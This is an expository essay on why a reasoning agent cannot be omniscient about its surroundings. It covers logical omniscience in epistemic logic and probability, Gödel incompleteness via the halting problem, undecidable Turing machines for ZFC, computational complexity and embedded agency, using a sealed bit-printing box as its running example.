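# Why a reasoning agent cannot be omniscient about its surroundings: incompleteness, probability and the need for observation

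## Three ways of not knowing, and what logical omniscience means

Logical omniscience means knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one knows. No person or machine has it. It became a problem in the 1960s, when philosophers built formal models of knowledge in which every knower was logically omniscient. The axioms of probability theory raise a similar problem because they require certainty about every logical truth. The problem is studied in logic, probability theory and agent foundations, which is the study of what agents can be in principle. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, such as a person or a robot. Much of the work asks what an agent with limited time should believe about things it could work out but has not. This is easily confused with a separate question, which is how much an agent with unlimited time would still have to learn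 by observation.

### A sealed box that prints bits

Suppose a sealed box prints a 0 or a 1 every second, and an agent wants to predict the bits. The agent has the text of the program that the box runs. The program holds a number from 0 to 15. Each second it prints 1 if the number is 8 or more and 0 if it is less, then multiplies the number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. The agent also knows that the starting number, called the seed, is 0. The numbers therefore run 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, and the box prints 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. An agent that has not yet done the arithmetic does not know the fourth bit, although it has all the information it needs about the box and the bit follows from that information as a theorem follows from axioms.

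A longer program could keep the agent calculating for years, and its ignorance in the meantime would be of the same kind. This is usually called logical uncertainty. In the abstract that accompanies *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a reasoner in this state as one that knows a program and the language it is written in, but not its output. They add that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

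Now suppose a perfect reasoner knows the program but not the seed. It can work out the whole output for each of the sixteen possible seeds, but it has to watch the box to learn which seed is inside. If the first bit is 0, eight seeds remain. A second 0 leaves five, and a third leaves three (0, 4 and 7). If the fourth bit is 1, only 0 and 7 remain, and the fifth bit distinguishes them. The agent can then predict every later bit. With a 128-bit seed there would be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates, and a perfect reasoner would proceed in the same way. A real one could have more than enough output to determine the seed but no practical way to find it, so the hidden seed can leave an agent with logical uncertainty as well as a missing fact.

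Finally, take the program out and put in a radioactive source with a detector, so that the box prints 1 whenever the detector clicks within the second. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in the present state of the source determines whether it will produce a click in the next second. The agent may understand the device completely and own a printout of a billion earlier bits, and it still has to wait for the next one. The printout does help with something else, namely the proportion of ones and so the chance of a click. (Deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics exist. Someone who accepts one of them will count this device as another box with a hidden seed, though one that nobody can read in advance.)

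Reasoning alone cannot remove empirical uncertainty, because the facts at hand fit several possible worlds. Both the hidden seed and the next click are uncertain in this way, but only the seed is already fixed. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) recounts the mathematician Émile Borel's point that it makes perfect sense to be uncertain about a coin after tossing it and before looking at it. Once the radioactive box has printed a bit under a cover, that bit is also fixed but unknown, like the seed, and lifting the cover reveals it.

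### Logical omniscience in the logic of knowledge

Epistemic logic treats "the agent knows that" as an operator, written K, with its own rules. Its standard semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent knows a sentence φ if φ is true in every world compatible with its information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard that she cannot see. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks. There are four possible worlds, depending on whether there is a hen and whether there is a dog, and the clucking rules out the two without a hen. Both remaining worlds have a hen, so Zoe knows that there is one. Only one of them has a dog, so she does not know whether the yard contains a dog.

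This treats missing facts naturally, but it also makes every agent logically omniscient. If ψ follows logically from φ, there is no possible world in which φ is true and ψ false. So if φ is true in all of an agent's remaining worlds, ψ is too, and by definition the agent knows ψ. The same result follows from the rules, without reference to worlds. The generalization rule allows the step from "φ is a theorem" to Kφ. An axiom, which logicians also label K, reads K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). Suppose the agent knows φ, and φ → ψ is a theorem. By generalization it knows φ → ψ, and by the axiom it then knows ψ. On this account, an agent with the program and the seed would know the trillionth bit without doing any multiplication.

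Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven conditions that go by the name "logical omniscience". Few people would object to the condition that an agent that knows "A and B" also knows A. Knowledge of all valid sentences is much harder to accept, since a valid sentence may be a million symbols long. The strongest condition is closure under entailment (whoever knows φ knows everything φ entails), which implies all the others. Closure under known implication falls in between, and says that whoever knows φ and knows φ → ψ also knows ψ. Each such step seems easy, but the condition applies again to its result, so an agent that knows a set of axioms and always satisfies the condition already knows everything that a chain of these steps can derive from them, however long the chain.

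The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka recognized the difficulty in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the book that introduced the possible-worlds treatment. He wrote that we cannot infer that a person knows q just because he knows p and q follows from p, since he may not see the connection. In a later paper, reprinted in a collection of his essays (Hintikka 1989), he stated the assumption as "everyone knows all the logical consequences of what he knows" and called it obviously mistaken.

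In 1962 Hintikka nevertheless kept his rules but reinterpreted them. He argued that someone who knows p and professes not to know its consequence q is not contradicting himself, but that his position is "indefensible" because an argument he would accept could lead him to q. Roderick Chisholm replied that the word is misapplied, since it may be true that the person has not drawn the conclusion, and a true report is not indefensible. Jago adds that some sentences are too long for any physical agent to parse, so there is no argument for them that the agent would accept. If the definition requires only that a proof exist, whether or not the agent could follow it, then "indefensible" just means that q is provable from p, which gives no reason to say that the agent knows q. The objection seems to succeed, leaving the rules as a description of an idealised reasoner, or of what is implicit in a real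 reasoner's knowledge.

Implicit knowledge is a poor guide to action. In *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, Ho gives the example of a chess player who must move soon. The rules of chess may entail a winning strategy, but that is useless to a player who has not found it. Likewise, a map that implies the shortest route does not help a travelling salesman who has not worked it out. Jago argues that deduction can yield new information, since mathematicians plainly learned something when they found a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for n greater than 2). One could object that the conclusion of a valid argument is already in its premises, so the chess player is not ignorant of anything and logical uncertainty is not real uncertainty, but anyone who holds this view has to explain why the mathematicians were so surprised.

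### Logical omniscience in probability theory

Logical omniscience remains a problem when degrees of belief replace knowledge. Hosni and Landes define a probability function on sentences by three conditions. Every tautology has probability 1 and every contradiction has probability 0. If φ follows from θ, then P(θ) ≤ P(φ). If θ and φ exclude each other, then P(θ or φ) = P(θ) + P(φ). In probabilistic form, logical omniscience is the requirement that every logical truth get probability 1. Probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey these conditions, includes this requirement, which Dogramaci (2018) calls implausible in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*.

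An agent with little time has trouble meeting the second condition. Suppose an agent facing the hidden-seed box gives each seed a probability of 1/16. Given the program, "the seed is 0" entails that the fifth bit is 0. The sentences "the seed is 0" and "the seed is 0 and the fifth bit is 0" are therefore equivalent, and both must get 1/16. But if the agent has not yet run the program, it has no opinion about the fifth bit and will probably give the longer sentence half as much, 1/32. Suppose it trades at those prices in tickets that pay $32 if the sentence on them is true. Someone who has done the arithmetic can buy the ticket on the longer sentence from the agent for $1 and sell it the ticket on the shorter one for $2. The payoffs cancel whatever the seed is, so the agent loses a dollar. A set of bets that loses in every possible case is called a Dutch book, and *Embedded Agency* (2019)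 notes that an agent can guard against all Dutch books only if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

Bayes' theorem makes the same demand. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it has observed anything, and updating means revising them when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose the box has printed 0, 0, 0, 1. For the hypothesis "the seed is 7", P(H) is 1/16. P(E | H) is the probability of those four bits if the seed is 7, and it must be 0 or 1 because the program is deterministic. The agent can only find out which by running the program from 7. The program generates the numbers 7, 6, 1, 8 and prints the bits 0, 0, 0, 1, so P(E | H) is 1. The agent must also run the other fifteen seeds, because P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all sixteen. Only seeds 0 and 7 fit, so P(E) is 2/16 and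 each of the two ends up with probability 1/2. This takes about a minute with sixteen seeds. If each run takes a century, the agent has a prior and evidence but cannot update, because it does not know what its hypotheses imply. *Embedded Agency* says that each hypothesis must "clearly declare which probabilities it assigns to which observations".

The theorem also has no obvious place for learning by thinking. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to some distant bit of the known program, computes the bit, and moves to 0 or 1 without observing anything about the box. A commenter under the forum post *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* proposes counting the finished calculation as the observation. In the commenter's example, a reasoner begins undecided whether 4 is prime, finds a factor, and updates downwards like any Bayesian. But the starting point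 already breaks the axioms, since "4 is prime" contradicts arithmetic and should have had probability 0. The reasoner has to give some probability to impossible cases, and ordinary probability theory has no rule for how much to give or to which cases.

### Which logical truths?

How strong the requirement is depends on what counts as a logical truth. The same post distinguishes two readings. Boolean omniscience is certainty about every truth-table tautology, meaning every sentence that is true however one assigns true and false to its simplest parts, such as "The next ball is white or it is not white." Deductive omniscience is certainty about every theorem, including those that depend on "for all" and "there exists" and on axioms about numbers.

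A truth table for n simple sentences has 2ⁿ rows. At n = 300, that exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no real agent can achieve even Boolean omniscience in general. But the table is finite, so a program could complete it given enough time. A program here is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows step by step, with as much memory as it needs. It halts if it finishes. Something is computable if a program always halts with the answer, or with an approximation to any requested accuracy. Whether a sentence is a Boolean tautology is therefore computable.

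Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers, covering zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A machine can check a proof line by line, so a program can go through all possible PA proofs in order and halt when it reaches a proof of a given sentence. If no proof exists, the program runs forever, and no amount of waiting will show that there is no proof. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Gödel's theorem shows that, if PA is consistent, some truths about numbers have no proof in PA. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) proves that the beliefs of a logically omniscient agent are not computable even in pure first-order logic, which has no axioms about numbers.

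The post argues that a Bayesian needs only the Boolean kind. Nobody has to be certain of Fermat's Last Theorem to play poker or predict the colour of the next ball from an urn. The author imagines a language of simple sentences about points in space and time, such as "this point is blue at this second", and assigns a probability to every combination of them. Boolean tautologies automatically get probability 1 because these probabilities sum to 1, and Fermat's theorem isn't among the sentences that need a probability.

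A commenter replied with an example in which the agent's hypotheses are programs, as they are under Solomonoff's prior (a weighted mixture of all computable ways of generating data). One such program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's theorem and, if it finds one, prints exactly what the agent has observed so far. The agent must know whether this program ever prints anything, which amounts to knowing whether the theorem is true. The author conceded that this was a powerful counterexample, though he still doubted that it gives the theorem itself a probability. Another commenter had remarked that a language unable to express the theorem gives it no probability, which is different from giving it one below 1. Boolean omniscience is therefore enough for an agent with a limited language, but anyone who wants an agent to consider arbitrary programs as explanations of its data has to deal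 with deductive omniscience.

### Laplace's demon and the bounded agent

The best-known description of a being with no uncertainty comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that is powerful enough to analyse these data. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain for such an intellect, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Its foresight requires perfect logic, complete data and a world with deterministic laws, and no improvement in the demon could make the laws deterministic. Laplace used the demon to explain why human beings, who fall far short of it, need probabilities.

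A bounded agent has finite time, memory and data. Between it and the demon there is room for an agent with perfect logic and ordinary data, and most of the theory of ideal reasoning concerns that one. They fare differently when they try to predict the next bit:

| | Known program, known seed | Known program, hidden seed | Radioactive source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded agent | If it has time to run the program | If it has enough printout and time to search the seeds | No |
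| Logically omniscient agent, no printout | Yes | No | No |
| Logically omniscient agent, long printout | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laplace's demon in a deterministic world | Yes | Yes, from the state of the machinery | Yes, since there the source too obeys deterministic laws |

### Two senses of "probabilistic omniscience"

An agent that cannot know the truth value of every statement might still try to assign every statement the right probability. This ideal can be called "probabilistic omniscience", but the phrase has no settled use, and "the right probability" can mean two things.

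Logical omniscience can mean coherence over all sentences, which requires that the agent's probabilities obey the axioms and that every theorem get probability 1. A coherent agent is certain of each bit output by the program whose seed it knows. Coherence puts very few constraints on its beliefs about the hidden seed. Two agents can both be coherent even if one assigns equal probability to all sixteen seeds and the other assigns probability 0.9 to seed 3.

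It can also mean knowing the true chances. If the radioactive source makes the box print 1 with chance 0.7, an agent with this knowledge assigns 0.7 to the next bit being 1, but it still loses about three bets in ten if it always bets on 1. Coherence does not guarantee this knowledge, since an agent that assigns 0.5 every time can satisfy all the axioms. In the hidden-seed box, the seed fixes every bit, so each bit's true chance of being 1 is either 0 or 1, and knowing the chances would mean knowing the bits.

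## What Gödel's theorem shows about an agent's knowledge

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that an agent that knew every theorem of its axioms would still not know every truth about numbers. According to the encyclopedia article *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, his first theorem is that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic has statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. A system is consistent if no sentence and its negation can both be proved in it. Gödel's own proof used a sentence about its own provability. A shorter proof, which starts from Turing's result about halting, is more useful here because machines in an agent's surroundings either halt or run forever.

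### Why no program can decide halting

Suppose someone claims to have a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always halts, and correctly outputs whether p halts on x. H can then be used to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever".

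When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's answer is that D halts, and it halts if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases. Since the argument assumes nothing about how H works, no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Restricting the question to programs without input does not make it easier, because one can always write the input x into the first lines of the program p.

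### From halting to incompleteness

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms together with rules of proof, and suppose four things about it:

1. A program can list all of T's theorems, one after another. This is true of PA, for example.
2. T can express "M halts" for every program M, and it can follow any finite computation, so that if M does halt, T proves that it does.
3. T is right about halting. Whenever it proves "M halts" or "M never halts", the sentence is true.
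4. T is complete about halting. For every M it proves one of the two sentences.

The blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* explains why these assumptions cannot all be true. If they were, we could find out whether a program M halts by listing the theorems of T until "M halts" or "M never halts" appears. The fourth assumption guarantees that one of them will appear, and the third that it is true. This procedure would decide halting for every program, which is impossible. So if T satisfies the first three assumptions, it fails the fourth, which means that for some program M it proves neither sentence.

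This M never halts. If it did, T could prove it with a proof that lists each step up to the halt. "M never halts" is therefore a true sentence that T cannot prove.

The third assumption is stronger than consistency. A consistent theory cannot prove "M never halts" if M does halt, because it could also prove each step of M's run and so prove the opposite. But it can prove "M halts" when M runs forever, and no finite computation will expose the mistake. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is still enough. Let R be a program that searches T's theorems for "R prints something" and "R never prints anything" (R can refer to itself because a program can contain a copy of its own text). If R finds the first, it halts without printing. If it finds the second, it prints a 1 and halts. In either case T could prove each step of this finite run and so prove the opposite of the theorem R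 found. A consistent T therefore proves neither sentence. *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) also explains Gödel's original sentence in terms of halting.

Adding the missing truth as an axiom still leaves the theory incomplete. T together with "M never halts" satisfies the first three assumptions, so the same argument produces another program that the new theory cannot settle. Having a program add such axioms forever does not help either, since a program that lists the axioms can also list the theorems. Taking every true sentence of the form "M never halts" as an axiom would make the theory complete about halting, but no program could list its axioms, so no computing agent could use it.

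Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### From arithmetic to the surroundings

None of this mentions an environment yet. The argument that takes it there has three premises:

1. A program generates the agent's beliefs about which machines halt.
2. Those beliefs are right, and they include the result of every finite computation.
3. The environment can contain a machine that runs any given program for as long as the program lasts.

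The environment can therefore contain a machine that never halts, though the agent will never derive this, even if it knows the machine's complete program.

Any agent that is a computer satisfies the first premise. Observation does not change this much, since at any moment the agent has only a finite record of what it has seen, and a program can still list the theory when that record is added to the axioms. An endless supply of correct answers to halting questions would be different, but nobody knows of a physical source of them. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose denied the premise for human beings, arguing that people can see the truth of the sentence that the theory T cannot prove. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know that T is consistent. Gödel's argument establishes the conditional "if T is consistent, then the sentence is true", and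 T can prove that conditional as well.

If the second premise is false, the agent either believes something false about a machine or does not know the result of a finite computation, so it is not omniscient in that case either.

The third premise is the most questionable, because running a program "for as long as the program lasts" requires unlimited memory and time, which is a strong assumption about physics. The rest of the premise is harmless. As *PHYS771 Lecture 3* explains, Turing showed that a single universal machine can simulate any other, so the environment needs only a programmable computer. The agent itself may even be that computer, since *Embedded Agency* stresses that a real agent is part of its environment and made of the same pieces as the rest. If such an agent goes on listing theorems forever, then "this agent will never derive a contradiction" is a statement about the environment,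 and by the second theorem a consistent agent cannot derive it.

The agent's ignorance here differs from its ignorance of a bit that it has not yet computed. Suppose the agent knows PA and the machine's program. The missing sentence has no proof in PA, and in first-order logic everything that follows from a set of axioms has a proof, so the sentence does not follow from what the agent knows. Even an agent that knew all the consequences of PA would not know it. This ignorance also differs from ignorance of a hidden seed, since two machines that run the same program from the same start will do the same thing forever, and there is no further detail of the machine to look up.

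### A machine that checks set theory

The proof shows that an undecided program exists. People have written out such programs in full, as Turing machines, for ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), the standard axioms for mathematics. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a Turing machine as a finite set of states and an infinite tape of cells. At each step a head reads one cell. The symbol and the current state determine what the head writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next.

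A machine starts on a blank tape, searches all possible proofs in ZFC, and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. It halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first small machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle in May 2016. It had 7,910 states and used a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman in place of a direct search for contradictions. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the machines that followed. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states in the same month, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four more records came in October 2026, with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. The last of these, Vladimir Reshetnikov's machine of 21 October, is the smallest on the list. It uses two tape symbols, so it needs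 430 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol, and these would fit into about half a kilobyte.

Part of the reduction comes from checking a simpler theory. Ligocki and House explain that Wade's machine, like O'Rear's, looks for a contradiction in set theory without the axioms of choice and regularity. This doesn't change whether the machine halts, because any proof of a contradiction in ZFC can be translated into one in the weaker theory. The 230-state machine uses a still smaller theory. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), this theory appears to have a single axiom schema (a pattern that stands for infinitely many axioms), and it is consistent if and only if ZFC is.

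Ligocki and House also warn that the machines down to 432 states could contain small bugs, because as far as they knew nobody had formally verified them. The three smallest machines have proofs written for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. BusyBeaverWiki credits the AI system Claude with helping to formalise all three.

Nobody knows the smallest number of states a machine needs for its behaviour to be beyond what ZFC can settle. Five are too few, because mathematicians have settled the behaviour of every five-state machine by methods available in ZFC. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 are enough. Stronger axioms settle the 215-state machine. If we add to ZFC the axiom that there are arbitrarily large "subtle cardinals", which are infinite sizes far beyond any that ZFC can prove to exist, we can prove that ZFC is consistent. But BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that this stronger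 theory cannot settle.

Suppose the sealed box contains the 215-state machine and prints a 0 for every step, or a 1 if the machine halts. An agent that knows the program and reasons in ZFC can work out any particular bit, given enough time. The trillionth bit takes a trillion steps. If ZFC is consistent, every bit is 0, and ZFC has a proof of this for each individual bit but no proof that all of them are 0. The agent may still be confident that they are, as most mathematicians are, but its confidence must be based on something other than a proof from these axioms.

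### Undecidable physics

Even physical systems that do not look like computers can raise the same difficulty. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions can imitate any Turing machine. The digits of the particle's position encode the tape's contents. Moving the head along the tape corresponds to stretching one coordinate and squeezing another, which shifts the digits by one place. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region then depends on whether the machine halts, and no program can answer that for every starting point. Questions about the particle's long-run behavior are therefore undecidable even for someone who knows its starting position exactly, whereas ordinary chaos makes prediction hard because small errors in the starting position grow.

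This is hard to defend as a claim about real particles, because the tape is only as long as the string of digits in a particle's position. In a box one metre wide, specifying a position to within the width of an atom takes about 33 binary digits per coordinate. A longer tape needs more precise positions, and an endless one needs unlimited precision, but heat and quantum effects would wipe out the fine digits long before that.

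*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) shows that no program can always determine whether a quantum material has a spectral gap, given the rule by which its particles interact. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a system from its lowest energy state to the next one, and whether a material has a gap affects how it behaves at low temperatures. The proof uses particles on a square grid, each interacting only with its neighbours and by the same rule everywhere. It constructs rules for which the existence of a gap depends on whether a given Turing machine halts. It follows that for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, there is a rule for which the axioms neither prove nor disprove that the material has a gap.

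This result does not depend on knowing any position with unlimited precision, but it applies to an infinite grid. For a finite piece of material, a long enough calculation gives the energies. The paper points out that a grid may behave one way up to some enormous size and differently beyond it, so measurements on small samples can mislead. The rules are also artificial, with a large number of possible states for each particle, and no known material obeys them.

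### Does incompleteness matter in a finite world?

The infinite tape, the endless digits and the infinite grid are all open to the objection that the universe is finite. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Gödel's proofs depend on the natural numbers being an infinite set. His example of a finite domain is arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, in which sums and products wrap around, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A program can settle every statement about this domain by checking cases. For example, it can check the nine pairs to find out whether every number x has a partner y with x + y = 0. Hibbard argues that the universe is finite, that finite sets are adequate for describing it, and that definitions of AI agents should avoid infinite sets and the problems that come with them.

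For machines the objection is correct. A machine with n bits of memory, counting everything that affects its behaviour, has at most 2ⁿ configurations. If it follows fixed rules and has not halted after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a configuration and will cycle forever. The program with the numbers from 0 to 15 is back at its starting number after 16 steps. If the 215-state machine had only a finite tape, a finite calculation would settle whether it finds a contradiction before the tape runs out. So in a finite world the third premise is false, and Gödel's theorem does not show that there are facts about the environment that cannot be derived.

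A calculation that is guaranteed to end can decide whether a machine with finite memory halts, but the guarantee is of little use to an agent that has to carry out the calculation, because one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion configurations. This is a limit of running time and would exist without Gödel's theorem. The agent also needs to know how much memory the machine can get. If the agent knows no upper bound, it has to work out whether the machine would halt with any amount of tape, which is the halting problem for unlimited memory. Cosmologists have not settled whether the universe is finite. Incompleteness therefore seems to limit what an agent can derive about environments that might be infinite, while other limits apply first in a finite one.

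### What watching the machine can do

An agent that cannot derive whether a machine halts can still watch it run. If the machine halts, that refutes the claim that it never halts. If it is still running after some finite time, however long, the agent has learned only that it has not halted yet, so watching alone can never prove the claim.

Tozzi (2026), in *Persistence and Computational Observability in the Halting Problem*, illustrates this with 240 synthetic runs, of which 160 halted after widely differing times and 80 continued throughout a window of a million steps. After 100 steps, an observer could identify 2 of the halting runs (1.25%). After 300,000 steps, an observer could identify 147 (91.88%), but the other 13 still looked exactly like the 80 that continued. The percentages depend on the halting times that Tozzi chose, so they do not apply to programs in general. Whatever the halting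 times, however, an observer cannot distinguish a run that halts after the observation ends from one that never halts.

An agent can prove more by watching a machine if it also knows the right theorem. Let BB(n), the "busy beaver" function, be the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when it starts on a blank tape. *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* explains that an n-state machine that runs for more than BB(n) steps must run forever. So anyone who sees a five-state machine take its 47,176,871st step, which a computer can reach in seconds, knows that the machine will never halt.

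BB(215) is also a definite whole number. An agent that knew it could run the ZFC machine for that many steps and then be certain whether it ever halts. But if ZFC is consistent, ZFC cannot prove what the number is, because that proof, together with the finite run, would prove ZFC's own consistency. No general method gives the agent a safe upper limit either, because BB(n) eventually exceeds every computable function.

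Observation can neither prove nor disprove some claims. For example, every finite printout is compatible with both "this box will print infinitely many 1s" and its negation.

### What Gödel's theorem does not show

Gödel's theorem does not make any particular everyday fact unknowable. An agent can find out whether the hen is in the yard or the kettle has boiled by looking, and whether a machine will halt within the next thousand steps by calculating. The undecided sentences about machines in the proofs above are claims about an unlimited future. The theorem also does not explain the agent's ignorance of the hidden seed or the radioactive source, which would remain even if its arithmetic were complete.

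For every theory of the right kind, there is a machine whose behavior it cannot settle. But for every machine, some correct theory does settle its behavior, if only by including the answer as an axiom. So the theorem does not identify a truth that no agent could ever know. An agent with a weaker theory lacks a reason to trust the extra axiom.

Gödel's theorem does not apply to some theories. Hibbard mentions Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of the natural numbers but not multiplication of one variable by another. Although its domain is infinite, it is complete, and a program can decide every sentence in it. However, it cannot express many of the truths about numbers that PA can.

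Finally, an open question may well have a proof that nobody has found. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers in turn and halts exactly if it finds one greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. A 15-state machine similarly halts exactly if a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős is false. Both conjectures are open, and either could be independent of ZFC, but no one has shown that. An agent trying to decide today whether the 25-state machine halts therefore cannot tell whether it needs another axiom or just more time to think.

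## Limits that come from being finite and part of the world

An agent may run out of time before it can work out an answer, even when it needs no further information. For example, a program can always determine whether a sentence is a tautology by checking every row of its truth table, but the table for a sentence built from 100 simple statements has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that checks 10¹⁸ rows a second would take about 40,000 years to confirm that the sentence is a tautology, and each additional simple statement doubles the time.

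### What it costs to draw a consequence

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size n. A method counts as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² (polynomial time), and as inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers is efficient because it takes about n² steps.

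Nobody knows an efficient method for recognising tautologies. The problem is in the class coNP, because you can quickly confirm that a sentence is not a tautology if you are given a row of its truth table in which it is false. It is also coNP-complete, so an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in coNP. Such a method exists only if P = NP, meaning that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume they do.

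In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could search for a proof. No program can decide in general whether a sentence has a proof, but a program can decide whether it has one of at most n symbols by trying every such string. With n = 1,000 and only two symbols, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to try. Gödel noted that a much faster method might exist. If it took only about n or n² steps, he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, because one could choose n so large that a failed search would leave no reason to think further about the problem.

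The figure of 40,000 years assumes that a program checks every row of the table. Modern programs called SAT solvers look for a row that makes the sentence false and skip most of the table, because a conflict among a few statements can rule out an enormous number of rows at once. They handle many sentences with more than a million simple statements. But they fail in practice on some sentences that people find obvious, such as the claim that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Writing out this claim takes about a million simple statements, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. A person sees that it is true by counting. Aaronson describes the solvers of his time as trying one placement after another for an exponential number of steps. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of methods can do no better on this sentence, although methods with built-in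 rules for counting can. So an agent may find many consequences with little computation, but it cannot rely on this for every sentence.

### Knowing how to find the answer

Aaronson argues that complexity explains failures of logical omniscience better than computability does, because almost every problem people want to solve is computable. A program could work out whether White can force a win at chess, so the halting problem does not explain why people who know the rules do not know the answer. In another example, which he borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so it is unclear whether a list of the facts these people know should include the factors.

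Aaronson proposes describing an agent's knowledge by the methods it has. Knowing how to multiply means having a method that answers every question of the form "What is a × b?" in a reasonable time. An agent can have this method but lack a fast one for factoring. The best factoring method that Aaronson cites for ordinary computers takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps for an n-digit number.

An agent that can efficiently compute two functions can presumably also apply one to the output of the other, but repeating such steps need not let it compute everything. In 1965 Alan Cobham found a short list of rules that, however many times they are applied, produce exactly the functions a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time. The rules start from simple functions, including addition and multiplication but not exponentiation. They allow an agent to combine functions it already has, and to repeat a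 function as long as the intermediate results do not outgrow the input. An agent can therefore have every ability that follows from its other abilities, in Cobham's sense, and still be unable to play perfect chess on boards of every size, which provably takes exponential time.

The proposal depends on how one groups questions. "Is 432,150 composite?" is an instance of a problem people find hard, deciding whether a large number is composite, and of a trivial one, deciding whether a large number ending in 0 is composite. A person who notices the 0 knows the answer at once. The theory therefore also needs an account of which methods an agent recognises as applicable, which depends on what the agent has inferred.

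A more serious difficulty is that results about how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem imply nothing strict about any fixed size. Perfect play on the ordinary 8 × 8 board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps. That number is a constant, which counts as polynomial, so by this standard anyone who knows the rules of ordinary chess also knows how to play it perfectly. Aaronson replies that methods with absurd constants have turned out to be rare, so we can treat growth rates as explanatory until someone shows otherwise. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a bounded agent cannot play perfect chess because it cannot carry out 10⁶⁰ steps, and we learn that by counting steps, whatever complexity class the problem belongs to. Aaronson writes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience. He claims a solution only for the limiting case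 in which the questions grow without bound.

Aaronson points out that modern cryptography depends on problems that are hard on average, not just in a few rare cases. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short seed into a long string that no efficient method can distinguish from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but there are plausible candidates. If the sealed box ran one of them with a 128-bit seed, searching all the seeds at 10¹⁸ a second would take about ten trillion years. Before such a search finished, a bounded agent could not distinguish the box from one with a radioactive source that clicks half the time.

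### An agent inside the world it predicts

Even an agent that can calculate as fast as it likes has to exist somewhere. *Embedded Agency* shows why this matters by contrasting two agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and observes only on the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he is uncertain only about which game it is. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to predict and change, so she is smaller than it. The perfect reasoner who watches the sealed box from outside is in Alexei's position.

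An exact model of Emmy's world would have to include an exact model of Emmy, so it would be as large as she is before it covered anything else. Her memory also has too few states to distinguish every state of the world. If it has n bits, it can be in 2ⁿ states. If the rest of her world contains even one more bit that can vary independently, the world, including her memory, has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, so some different states of the world must correspond to the same state of her memory.

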